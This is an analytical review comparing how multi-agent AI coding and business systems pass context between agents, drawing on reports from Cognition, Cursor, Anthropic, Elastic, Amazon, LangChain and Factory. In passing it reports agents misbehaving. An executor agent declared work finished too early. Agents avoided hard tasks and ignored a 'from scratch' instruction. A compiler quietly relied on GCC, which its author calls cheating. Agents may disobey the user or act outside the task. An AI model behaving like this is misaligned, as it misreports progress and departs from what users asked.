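By April 2026 Cognition was selling systems in which several agents worked together. One reason Yan (2026) gives in *Multi-Agents* is that models have improved, including at condensing what they know for a collaborator. He has softened the first principle, so that agents should still share as much context as possible, such as sources, plans and to-do lists, but need not share full traces. He has revised the second principle to let several agents contribute intelligence while only one writes.

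Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's code, departs furthest from the original advice. Devin submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging them. Devin Review reads the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs in the code. Devin then deals with the bugs that Devin Review reports, and the two may repeat this several times before a person looks at the pull request. Yan says this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

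He gives two main reasons. First, a reviewer that hasn't seen the specification has to reason backward from the code, so it can question things the coding agent accepted because the user asked for them, such as an insecure way of doing something. Second, the reviewer starts without the commands, errors and abandoned ideas that fill the coding agent's context after hours of work. Models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows, an effect known as context rot.

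These reasons lead to different advice about briefs. If the problem is the length of the reviewer's context, a paragraph listing the user's requirements should do no harm and might help, because it would add almost nothing to that length. If knowing the specification makes a reviewer less critical, even one paragraph could hurt. Yan doesn't report trying such a brief. His finding supports withholding the coding agent's trace, but it leaves open whether the reviewer should also go without the user's instructions.

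According to the published figures, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request written by Devin, and roughly 58% of them are severe, counting logic errors, missed edge cases and security vulnerabilities. Yan doesn't say how many pull requests this covers, who judged the severity, or how many of the reported bugs were false alarms. The average also depends on the quality of Devin's code, since a worse coding agent would give the reviewer more bugs to find.

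"Works best" implies that Cognition somehow compared reviewers that had read the coding agent's trace with reviewers that had not, but it published only the conclusion. Without the score of a reviewer that had read the trace, two bugs per pull request could be an improvement or a decline.

Cognition has since added a page to the product that shows customers whether each reviewer's findings were fixed, rejected or ignored. Totals from that page would give only a rough false-alarm rate, because a coding agent can reject a real bug or "fix" something that was never wrong.

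The migration shows why the coding agent's context still matters. Suppose the coding agent has the billing restriction in its context and converts eleven of the twelve tables. A reviewer with a clean context might well report the twelfth, the billing table, as an oversight, and the coding agent then has to reject a finding that looks reasonable. If compaction has removed the restriction from its context by then, it will probably accept the finding and convert the table. If it had converted all twelve tables at the start, the reviewer would have had no reason to object.

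Yan recognizes this problem and says the coding agent has to filter the reviewer's findings using what it knows of the user's instructions and earlier decisions. Otherwise the two agents can loop, disobey the user or do work outside the task. So the reviewer can work without this context only because the coding agent still has it. In *The Age of Async Agents*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Yan describes tuning Devin to tell which comments to act on and which to dispute. He thinks current models are reasonably good at this with some dedicated prompting, but he doesn't say how many findings Devin wrongly accepted.

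### A "smart friend" that gets everything

Cognition took the opposite approach when a weaker model called on a stronger one. In October 2025 it released SWE-1.5, a fast coding model somewhat weaker than the best available, and paired it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Windsurf, its code editor. SWE-1.5 did the work and could call Sonnet 4.5, its "smart friend", when a problem looked difficult.

Each call to the stronger model is a handoff, and the smaller model would normally have to choose what to include. Cognition instead sent the stronger model a copy of the smaller model's full context. Yan calls this an 80/20 solution, one that gets most of the benefit for little effort. Cognition also had the smaller model ask broad questions, such as what it should do next, and let the stronger model decide what was worth discussing.

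This is the best argument in either post for sharing the full trace. Without the fork, the less capable model would have to choose what to tell the more capable one, and it is difficult to judge what a more capable reader needs to know.

But a fork contains only what the smaller model has already seen. If that model never opened an important file, the stronger model tends to invent a theory about it. Cognition had to teach the stronger model to reply that the smaller one should read the file and ask again. It also encouraged the stronger model to raise problems that the smaller model hadn't asked about. Yan says that tuning the stronger model's replies can make up for gaps in what it received.

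The design didn't really work with SWE-1.5 because, Yan says, the model wasn't good enough at detecting when it needed help or choosing what to ask. The full trace can't fix that, because a model that doesn't detect that it is stuck never makes the call. The next model, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted. Yan suggests some partial remedies, such as requiring at least one call per task or a call for every merge conflict, where two sets of changes touch the same code.

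The design did work when both models were strong. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in its product, and Yan reports real gains in the trickiest scenarios. With two strong models, the main question was which was better at a given job, such as debugging or writing tests.

Yan doesn't say how large the gains were, though he says the pairing closed a small part of the performance gap for SWE-1.5. Neither result compares a fork with a short, well-written question sent to the same stronger model, so the fork's contribution is unknown. That contribution is worth measuring because Ganz and colleagues found that a weaker model's trace could hinder a stronger model that took over its task. A smart friend only gives advice, so a bad trace may do less harm, or the friend may repeat the weaker model's misunderstanding with more confidence.

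### Managers and their managed Devins

For larger jobs, Cognition lets one Devin manage others. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), the main session divides the task and gives each piece to a managed Devin, which has its own virtual machine and starts with "a clean slate" and a narrow focus. Cognition explains that a single session handling too many things accumulates context and does each of them worse. In June 2025, Yan had proposed a compression model for that problem.

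According to Cognition's documentation, the manager briefs each child session with a specific prompt and can attach a playbook, a reusable set of instructions. It can also send corrections later, which the lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 system couldn't do. By default, the manager starts the children without asking the user, but a setting lets the user review each batch first. In the migration, that review would give the user a good chance to notice that the billing restriction was missing.

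The manager can read each worker's full trajectory to see where the worker got stuck and divide the next task better. In the Anthropic design, the parent agent gets only a final message. A manager that remembered the billing restriction and checked the worker's record could find the converted table there, even if the worker's summary left it out.

Yan's April post describes several problems with these handoffs, including managers' tendency to write overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the managers lacked detailed context on the codebase. Anthropic had the opposite problem of briefs that were too short. The two findings are compatible if they concern different parts of a brief. For example, a manager that has never read the date-handling code shouldn't specify which function to change, but only the manager can pass on what the user has forbidden.

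Managers also assumed that they shared state with their child agents when they didn't. In the migration, a manager might write "convert the tables we agreed on" to a child that never saw the agreement. A full trace would fix this because it would include the agreement. But if the state is a set of files, a full trace could make things worse by describing edits that exist only on the manager's machine. Yan doesn't say which kind of state he means.

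Finally, child agents didn't by default tell their manager about discoveries that other child agents needed. Yan attributes this to training, since models hadn't practiced in settings where such messages were necessary. This is the same problem as the second failure in the Flappy Bird example, but in a real product. One agent learns or decides something after the handoff, and the others continue working without that information.

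Cognition tried letting agents talk freely. The Latent Space episode describes a tool that let any Devin agent message any other or create new ones. The result was chaotic, and the most practical arrangement was still to have one Devin divide the work among others that were mostly isolated.

Yan reports that Cognition noticed these problems, but not how often they happened. He says each took dedicated work to fix, but doesn't describe the fixes or give error rates before and after. He also doesn't report trying the same manager and child agents with the full trace passed down, which is the comparison his 2025 advice would suggest.

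The managed Devins don't quite fit the rule that only one agent writes, either. Cognition suggests using them to rewrite old components in independent batches, with one Devin for each batch. These Devins write in parallel, so the rule holds only within each batch. This probably works because such tasks leave few decisions open. In another suggested use, moving from one icon library to another, the manager writes a reusable instruction for each piece before any child Devin begins, so it makes many of the shared decisions before splitting up the work.

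### Devin Fusion and the price of context

Cognition's next design, Devin Fusion, announced on 29 June 2026, passed less context between agents, largely to save money. Kira (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Devin Fusion*, a post for the AI customer-service company eesel. A "main agent" running on one of the strongest models plans the work, interprets anything ambiguous and does the final review. A cheaper "sidekick" explores the codebase, writes code and tests, and fixes minor errors.

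ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), a summary of the announcement, explains that the smart friend was costly because every call sent the full context to a second model at full price. The discount on stored text that one model has already processed doesn't apply to another. In Fusion, each agent keeps its own running context, and neither sends its whole trace to the other.

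Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) gives the cost of a typical benchmark task on Claude Fable 5.1 as $2.68. About 70,000 tokens of new input accounted for $0.84 of that, or $12 per million tokens, while stored input cost $0.25 per million. At those rates, sending this model a 100,000-token trace from another agent would cost about $1.20, nearly half the price of the whole task, while rereading the same text from storage would cost 2.5 cents.

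Yan explained the resulting handoffs at a conference panel, written up in *The State of Model Routing* (Yan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026). The supervising model gets filenames, a general account of the work or a carefully prepared summary, and can open files to check them. He also advised keeping contexts below 100,000 tokens when possible and avoiding anything above 200,000, because models perform worse with more. In 2025 he had written that ideally every action would be informed by everything else. The newer advice is based on experience, not a published test. In the *EdgeBench* comparison, a million-token window beat one of 200,000, which counts against a fixed limit.

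Fusion can also change models partway through a task. It does this during compaction, when the system would lose the discount on stored text anyway, so the new model takes over from a summary. This timing makes sense for cost, but it means the model changes at the same step where Salle and colleagues found that prohibitions often disappear. The accounts of Fusion give no figures on which instructions remain after the switch.

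Cognition reports scores on FrontierCode, its own test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. In June, Fusion scored 47.9 at $2.38 per task, compared with 48.8 at $3.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.8 at $3.64 for GPT-5.5. The advertised saving of 35% matches the comparison with GPT-5.5. The saving against Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Fusion, was about 27%. By August, Fusion scored 63.2 at $1.43, and Fable 5.1 alone scored 63.6 at $2.68.

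These results are fairly encouraging for short handoffs, because Fusion would probably not have come within half a point of a single strong agent if the messages between the two agents had lost much that the benchmark checks. But an average can hide large losses on particular tasks. Cognition published one example, a difficult front-end feature on which delegating to the sidekick cut the score from 54 to 27. Delegation worked well for two jobs that were more mechanical, making it 62% cheaper to modernize a JavaScript file, with no loss of quality, and 32% cheaper to remove an old library from a Go codebase.

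Cognition explains the bad result by saying that delegation backfires when "the judgment is the deliverable". That may be right, but the sidekick was a weaker model and lacked the main agent's context, and either could have halved the score. Giving the same sidekick the main agent's full trace would help separate these causes. If the score rose back toward 54, the handoff caused the drop, but if it stayed near 27, the sidekick probably wasn't capable of the work. Either result would still come from a single task.

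Fusion also divides work as the edit-apply models that Yan used as a warning in 2025 did, with a stronger model deciding and a cheaper one carrying out its instructions. The sidekick is far more capable than those models were, and it can read the code and run tests, so a slight ambiguity in its instructions needn't lead to a wrong edit. On the panel, Yan said that Cognition was experimenting with training one model to give useful instructions and another to follow them. By October 2026, Cognition was still adding sidekick models, and its announcement for the newest, Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a benchmark score and a relative cost.

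The company's handoffs now differ a good deal in what they pass on:

| Handoff | What the receiver gets | Cognition's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent to reviewer | The changed code, with no shared history | A fresh look and a short context |
| Working model to smart friend | A fork of the full context | A partial context could leave the stronger model ill-informed |
| Manager to managed Devin | A prompt, sometimes a playbook | Narrow focus |
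| Managed Devin to manager | A report, with the full trajectory available | To divide later tasks better |
| Sidekick to main agent | Filenames or a summary | Cost |
| One model to its replacement | A compacted history | Cost |

Cognition gives more context to an agent that has to advise on another's work or learn from it, and less to one that needs independence or has a narrow job. In Fusion it gives less mainly because context is expensive. That reason could weaken quickly, since Fable 5.1's price for stored text was a quarter of the standard rate.

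## What do reports on large coding projects and enterprise agents say about handoffs?

While Cognition was settling on designs in which only one agent writes, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was letting hundreds of agents write to one codebase. A researcher at Anthropic tried something similar with sixteen agents. Both projects produced a lot of software that at least partly worked, so the agents must have had enough information to build it. But much of that information probably didn't come from other agents' messages.

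### Cursor's browser project

Cursor's first team of agents had no orchestrator. As Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it, and twenty agents did the work of two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

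Sharing more context might not have helped. Every agent could see what the others were doing, but nobody had assigned the difficult parts. Anthropic's vague research briefs similarly left undecided who should do what.

Cursor next divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. In February, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the redesigns in more detail. One version fixed the whole plan in advance, so it had to wait for the slowest worker and couldn't adjust to new problems. Another made a single "executor" responsible for planning, supervision and much else. The executor began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

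In Cursor's final design, a root planner holds the user's instructions and writes no code. It can give part of its scope to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker gets a task and its own copy of the code, but no information about the larger system. When the worker finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task. By then Cursor had dropped the judge because agents followed instructions to completion reasonably well. It had also dropped a separate agent for merging work because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

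An instruction may therefore pass through several planners before it reaches a worker. If each handoff preserved it 90% of the time, a worker three handoffs down would receive it 73% of the time. Lin doesn't report the actual rate.

The worker's report covers what it did, along with any concerns, findings and deviations from the task. This should help with a problem Cognition had, where child agents did not pass on useful discoveries. It would help less with the billing restriction, because a worker that never received the restriction would have no reason to report converting the billing table as a deviation.

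### What the output figures measure

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. At its peak, the system made roughly 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, and it made 10 million tool calls over the week. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Lin told Willison that Cursor wanted to see how a large group of agents would behave and never meant the browser to be usable software.

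These figures are good evidence that hundreds of agents could work without blocking one another, but they don't measure whether the workers understood the user. If half the workers misread their tasks, commits per hour could stay just as high, and commits correcting their mistakes would add to the total.

Lin says the rate of errors in the code stayed small and steady, but gives no number. Cursor deliberately accepted some errors. When it had required every commit to be fully correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Letting errors stand for a while made the system faster, but it also means another agent may have repaired a worker's misunderstanding before anyone noticed it.

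More useful evidence comes from Lin's examples of instructions that went wrong. When Cursor asked the agents building a browser to implement web specifications, they spent time on obscure features. Cursor assumed they would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after it added explicit instructions and time limits. It also told them to build the browser from scratch, but they still used outside libraries for parts they could have written. Cursor fixed this in a later run by listing the libraries they must not use.

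The library ban, like the billing restriction, is a prohibition. Its success suggests that a clearly worded prohibition can get through several layers of planners, or at least that the system can enforce it somehow. But Lin describes only one run and doesn't count violations. A ban on named libraries is also unusually easy to check, because this Rust project lists its outside libraries in a file.

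The earlier failure has more than one possible cause. Lin blames the instructions for not making clear which libraries were off limits, but the result would have looked the same if a planner had left "from scratch" out of its briefs. Cursor logged every message between agents, so it could have checked how many briefs included the phrase, though Lin published no such count.

Lin also found that constraints worked better than instructions. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" was more effective than a reminder to finish the work. This is slightly worrying if Salle and colleagues' results apply here, because they found that summaries lose prohibitions more often than requirements, and Cursor's agents summarize their own history when they run out of context. But Cursor put reminders about the goal in the agents' system prompts, which may have protected the most important rules.

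In Cursor's product, long-running agents propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they start work. Cursor explains in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) that a slightly wrong assumption can lead to a completely incorrect solution. In the preview, these agents wrote much larger pull requests than other agents, and users merged them at comparable rates. A merge is better evidence than a line count that the work matched what the user intended, because somebody accepted it. But the merge rate doesn't isolate the effect of the handoffs, because the product also had the new approval step and agents that checked each other's work.

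### A compiler built without an orchestrator

Anthropic's project used even less communication. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) dates the post to 5 February and notes that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the code.

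The agents coordinated through shared files, without an orchestrator or direct messages. Each session started with an empty context and the same prompt, written by Carlini. The agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared folder. When it finished, it merged its code with the other agents' code and removed the file, and a new session began. Agents also kept progress notes for later sessions, and an agent stuck on a bug would often record what it had already tried.

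Locks worked in Carlini's project, though they had failed at Cursor. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each task, and Git, the system that stored the code, prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Cursor's agents all competed for a single file. The projects also used different models, so the design of the lock may not fully explain the difference.

Each session was a takeover, with shared files in place of the previous agent's trace. In the earlier notation, if $g$ is Carlini's prompt and $p$ points to the code and notes, then

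$$f(T) = (g, p)$$

The software copied $g$ word for word into every session, so no agent had to restate it. The project therefore provides almost no evidence about how well agents preserve a user's intent when they write briefs. It does suggest having the software copy any rule that applies to every agent, instead of relying on an orchestrator to repeat it.

Agents learned from tests much of what they would otherwise have learned from messages. When one agent broke something, a later agent could discover it from a failing test without having seen the first agent's work. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the surrounding software. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the details in a log that agents could search. An agent could also run a quick check on 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell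 whether it had broken something.

This worked well as long as there were many separate failures to fix. But building the Linux kernel was one large task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug was probably in the selected files, and the test could narrow it down further. Each agent could now work on a different bug. A better brief might also have divided the work, but someone would first have had to find the bugs.

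### How a test can repair or hide a bad handoff

Suppose that a handoff loses a requirement with probability $q$. A test then detects the missing requirement with probability $d$, and an agent fixes it. The finished software lacks the requirement with probability

$$q(1-d)$$

A nearly perfect test suite makes it hard to judge handoffs from the final product. In a hypothetical project where tests catch 99% of lost requirements, a handoff that loses 30% of requirements leaves only 0.3% missing at the end, and one that loses 3% leaves 0.03%. The worse handoff would mostly show up as extra work and a higher bill.

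When no test covers a requirement, $d$ is zero and every loss remains. Carlini found that code written by language models often duplicates existing functions, perhaps because an agent doesn't find what another has already written. Duplicate code can pass every test, so Carlini assigned an agent to merge it.

The compiler's use of GCC is a clearer example. Carlini wanted a compiler with no dependencies. To start Linux on an x86 processor, the compiler had to generate some 16-bit code within a 32-kilobyte limit, but its output was over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini calls this cheating and attributes it to the limits of the model, so there is no reason to think that an agent lost the instruction. But a test of whether Linux starts would pass whether or not the compiler depended on GCC.

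Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem, and that passing them rarely means the job is done. Yan wrote in April 2026 that swarms of parallel writers still had little meaningful adoption, and has also said that showcase projects like these have simple success criteria. Browsers and compilers have public specifications, and models are trained on a good deal of text about both. A worker on such a project can therefore fill many gaps in its brief, but it couldn't fill in a company's private details this way, such as whether a finance team is still closing the quarter.

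A test could still protect the billing table by comparing its contents before and after the migration. Someone who knows about the restriction would have to write that test, preferably before any agent starts converting tables.

### Anthropic's advice to use fewer subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends fewer subagents for agents that serve shoppers or employees, which usually can't rely on a test suite while they work. Many companies had built an orchestrator on top of subagents from different teams, copying the company's organization chart. Anthropic suggests merging many of these subagents into one agent that loads "skills" (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) when it needs them. The agent finds its tools similarly, by searching short descriptions and loading the full definitions of the ones it needs.

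Anthropic gives five reasons to simplify a multi-agent system. Details often get lost between agents, teams build overlapping subagents that nobody owns, and their additions to the shared prompt contradict each other. Teams also test only their own parts, and the additional agents make the system slower. The first reason is about how well handoffs preserve information. The others are good reasons too, but most would still apply even if every handoff were perfect.

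Anthropic says that a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both a subagent design and a single agent with one enormous prompt. It links this claim to *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, which is for companies that sell online. In that guide, Shazal and Koen (2026) make the same comparison but say the single agent "consistently" did better on quality, often at lower cost and with less delay.

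Shazal and Koen don't report scores or the number of tasks or companies, and they don't explain how anyone judged quality. The difference between "frequently" and "consistently" matters because "frequently" allows for a fair number of cases in which subagents did better. Without the counts, readers can't tell which word is more accurate.

In the October article's one speed result, a customer found that a single agent ran roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent system. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report, notes that Anthropic doesn't name its customers. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* reports shopping carts up to 35% larger and shoppers 60% more likely to complete a purchase, but these are business results for shopping agents and don't compare designs.

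Shazal and Koen's argument is more persuasive than the published evidence. They call each handoff in a subagent design a "state-lossy operation" because the orchestrator has the shopper's cart, preferences and conversation, but a subagent gets only part of this. A return, for example, may require the order history, the current cart and the product catalog, so it doesn't fit within one subagent's area. They add that a handoff can use several times as many tokens and add several seconds.

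Folding in a subagent changes several things at once:

| | Orchestrator with subagents | One agent with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | The orchestrator selects what to pass on | The agent already has it |
| Instructions | A separate prompt for each subagent | A shared prompt, plus skills when needed |
| Tools | A separate set for each subagent | A shared set, often found by search |
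| Added delay | A handoff to the subagent | A model turn to load a skill |

If the single agent does better, any of these changes could be responsible. A more direct test would keep the subagents, their prompts and their tools, but give each subagent the whole conversation. If the subagents then matched the single agent, the missing context was probably the problem.

Such tests could use a method that Shazal and Koen recommend, which is to construct a conversation up to a chosen point, add the next user message and grade what the agent does. A company could start two runs from the same point, giving the subagent the brief in one and the full conversation in the other. Shazal and Koen also advise including long, messy and contradictory histories, since some failures never appear when the agent starts from a clean state.

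### Where Anthropic keeps subagents

Anthropic still recommends subagents when an agent performs measurably worse because its context is too full, or when tasks can run in parallel in contexts the system later discards. It also recommends them when an agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Anthropic continues to use the research system that produced the 90.2% result. Shazal and Koen also keep subagents for deep research, where a subagent can read many documents and return a short answer.

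They make another exception for a specialized agent with its own legal requirements, such as one for a pharmacy. That agent can take over the conversation with the user. They prefer this to having the orchestrator call the agent repeatedly, because they think the response gets worse with each exchange. Taking over also lets the specialist ask the user about anything the handoff left out.

One reported result supports using a separate agent. Anthropic compared ways of saving facts about a customer, such as a shoe size or a dietary restriction. A background agent that read the conversation achieved 13% higher fact recall on an internal test, apparently compared with having the main agent save facts as it worked. The main agent missed some facts because it was also handling other tasks. The background agent received only the user's and assistant's text, without tool results, so that it couldn't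 mistake a product description for a fact about the customer.

This is the closest Anthropic's commerce guidance comes to measuring retention. It suggests that a separate agent with one narrow job can preserve information better than a busy agent with the full context. Anthropic doesn't say whether 13% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, and the two designs differ in more than what the agents read. An orchestrator writing briefs may have the same problem as the busy shopping agent, but Anthropic didn't test that.

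Shazal and Koen enforce the most serious limits in software instead of relying on the agent's context. The software blocks changes to protected fields and requires approval before it applies a price change. In the migration, a database permission would prevent agents from changing the billing table even if every brief omitted the restriction.

### Other companies' experience

The security team at Elastic, a search and data company, found that a workflow that sends security alerts to specialized agents cost less than a single agent with 14 skills. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt compares the two using data from 36,822 real conversations. Investigating a Windows alert cost $3.42 with the single agent and $0.69 with the workflow.

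Elastic's and Anthropic's recommendations differ partly because they concern different tasks. Elastic's alerts arrive in large numbers and need similar investigations, so each specialist can have a fixed procedure in its prompt. A shopper, however, can change the subject at any time. Elastic also recommends a single agent when an analyst is exploring an alert and may need to change direction.

The cost comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the handoff either. Elastic's workflow uses code to collect data from at least 15 sources and close some low-risk alerts before any agent sees them, so it doesn't rely on an agent to include the data in a brief. Using specialists also avoids the search for the right skill. Both changes could lower the cost without making any message between agents more faithful.

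OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, published Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current models. In it, Neubig argues for single agents and gives the example of a coding system with separate agents for reproducing a bug, finding its source, editing the code and checking the result. If the agent that finds the source passes on only a summary, the later agents may not get details they need. If the checking agent needs to search the code itself, it may not have the tools. Neubig adds that a system with several agents is harder to maintain.

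Neubig's alternative is to give one agent all the tools and join the specialists' prompts together, as OpenHands was doing at the time. This changes the tools and prompts as well as the context, and Neubig offers no measurements. Neubig warned that too much text could distract the model and suggested retrieving only the relevant instructions. Anthropic's skills do something similar. Neubig would still use several agents when one of them has access to private information or when they represent different people.

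OpenHands has since become more favorable to multi-agent systems for long coding tasks. Its *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* is based on a 2026 paper by Geng and Neubig. It recommends trying the paper's multi-agent method, CAID, once a single agent has stalled, instead of giving that agent a larger budget.

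## Which developers changed the handoff itself and measured the effect?

Most of the comparisons so far have been between whole designs, such as one agent against several. A few companies have kept their agents much the same and changed the messages between them. Most of their tests concern what a subagent sends back, or how one agent condenses its own history. Two tests change the information a subagent receives before it starts, and only one of these evaluates context that an orchestrator chose.

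### Copying a message instead of rewriting it

The oldest of these tests comes from Amazon. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a supervisor (its name for the orchestrator) that relays work between specialist agents. If one specialist has written a program and another has to test it, the supervisor would normally repeat the whole program in its message to the tester. With Amazon's "payload referencing", the software detects a block of code in an incoming message and gives it a tag. The supervisor puts only the tag in its next message, and the software swaps the original code back in before the tester receives it.

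Shu and colleagues ran 30 software-development scenarios with this feature on and off, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every agent.

| | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Successful scenarios | 90% | 73% |
| Tokens per supervisor message | 374 | 539 |
| Supervisor's messaging time per turn | 35 seconds | 49 seconds |
| User's wait per turn | 169 seconds | 160 seconds |

The multi-agent system succeeded in 27 scenarios with the feature on and 22 with it off. Amazon's headline figure of 23% is the relative gain. A single agent with all the tools succeeded in 53% of the scenarios, so turning off this simple feature, which saves agents from retyping code, cut the multi-agent system's lead substantially, from 37 percentage points to 20.

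Retyping may have introduced mistakes, but Shu and colleagues don't report how often the supervisor damaged a block of code. Another possible cause is that the specialists did more work when the feature was on, as the longer wait suggests.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of Anthropic's advice to pass files instead of messages, although Amazon's tester receives the code directly and doesn't have to open a file. The supervisor still writes the instructions around the code. In the migration, a conversion script would arrive intact, but the billing restriction would arrive only if the supervisor included it. A system could tag the user's messages in the same way, which would preserve the restriction's wording, but only if the supervisor included the tag.

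LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found a similar fault on the way back to the user. In its supervisor design, only the supervisor could talk to the customer, so it had to restate each subagent's answer and sometimes got it wrong. Fu-Hinthorn (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, tested the design on the first 100 retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4o as the model. LangChain then made three changes:

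- The supervisor could forward a subagent's answer to the customer word for word.
- The software removed the supervisor's routing messages from the subagent's context.
- LangChain tried different names for the tool that delegates a task.

Together these changes raised performance by "nearly 50%". Fu-Hinthorn attributes most of the original problem to paraphrasing, which is plausible, but the post doesn't give a separate result for each change. It shows the scores only in charts and says they are "measured by XYZ", apparently an unfilled placeholder.

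A second comparison in the post gives the explanation some support. In LangChain's "swarm" design, subagents answer the customer directly and pass the conversation to each other. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor design and used fewer tokens. But the two designs also differ in who chooses the next agent, so paraphrasing may not account for the whole gap.

The tasks suited forwarding unusually well. LangChain had added six irrelevant subject areas, such as pharmacy and car repair, each with 19 tools, to see whether they would distract the agents. Each question still needed only one subagent, so the supervisor already had a complete answer and only had to forward it unchanged, whereas an orchestrator with five partial reports has to write a new one. The benchmark provides even less evidence about briefs, because the only change to what subagents received was the removal of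 the routing messages, and the effect of that change alone is unknown.

### Questioning an agent about a compressed history

Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring retention. Factory, which makes coding agents, chose hundreds of points in real coding sessions, 36,611 messages in all, and compressed the history at each point separately with its own method, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It then asked an agent working from each compressed version four kinds of question: what a particular fact was, which files the agent had changed, what to do next, and what it had decided earlier. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 5 and wasn't told which compression method had been used.

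In Factory's example, a debugging session began with a 401 error, which means a server has refused a login. With Factory's summary, the agent could give the error code and the exact address that produced it. With Anthropic's summary, it could give the code but not the address, and with OpenAI's, it could state only that users couldn't log in.

| Method | Overall | Accuracy | Tracking of files | Instruction following | Text removed |
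|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 3.70 | 4.04 | 2.45 | 4.99 | 98.6% |
| Anthropic | 3.44 | 3.74 | 2.33 | 4.95 | 98.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.35 | 3.43 | 2.19 | 4.92 | 99.3% |

Factory was ranking its own product, and its overall scores don't seem to match its stated method. It describes the overall score as a plain average of six dimensions, but the published dimension scores average 3.96 for Factory, 3.77 for Anthropic and 3.72 for the third product. Factory may have averaged each answer separately, since different kinds of question have different criteria. Using the plain averages, its lead over Anthropic is 0.19 points instead of 0.26.

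Factory credits its result to a summary with fixed sections for the goal, the files, the decisions and the next steps, but the methods differ in other ways too. Factory adds new material to an existing summary, while Anthropic's method rewrites the summary each time. Factory's summaries are also twice as long as OpenAI's (1.4% of the text versus 0.7%). Length can't explain much of the lead over Anthropic, whose summaries are nearly as long and also have sections. Factory would have to test its own method without the sections to find out what they contribute.

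Factory also didn't ask the same questions of an agent that still had the full history. All three methods scored poorly on tracking files, but an agent with 89,000 tokens of messages might also forget some files. Lists of changed files matter at a handoff because a worker can't report changes it has forgotten.

The near-perfect scores for instruction following depend mainly on whether the answer to Factory's question follows the requested format. None of the four kinds of question asks what the user had ruled out, so the scores don't contradict Salle and colleagues' finding that compaction often removes prohibitions. Asking the migration agent which tables it must leave alone would show whether the restriction had survived. Asking what to do next would be a harder test, because the question gives no hint that there is a restriction to remember.

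Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), most of them at JetBrains Research, compared three ways of handling an agent's history: keeping all of it, having a model summarize it, and leaving out older tool outputs. They tested these on SWE-bench Verified with five model configurations. Leaving out older outputs halved the cost compared with keeping the full history, and solved about as many tasks as summarizing did.

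That method removes only tool outputs, so everything the user wrote stays in the agent's context word for word, including a restriction in the fourth message. SWE-bench couldn't measure this advantage because its tasks begin with a single description of a bug, and no user adds a condition later.

Cursor published another comparison on 17 March 2026, in Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Cursor had trained its own coding model, Composer, to summarize its history as part of the task. If the finished work earns a reward, the training reinforces the summaries as well as the code. Cursor used hard tasks from its internal benchmark to compare these summaries with ones from a carefully tuned prompt. It ran the test twice, triggering a summary at 80,000 tokens and then at 40,000.

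The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, listed nearly a dozen sections to fill in, and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. These shorter summaries halved the error that compaction caused. Cassano and Rush don't give the number of tasks, and their text has no absolute scores, so the improvement could amount to many tasks or very few.

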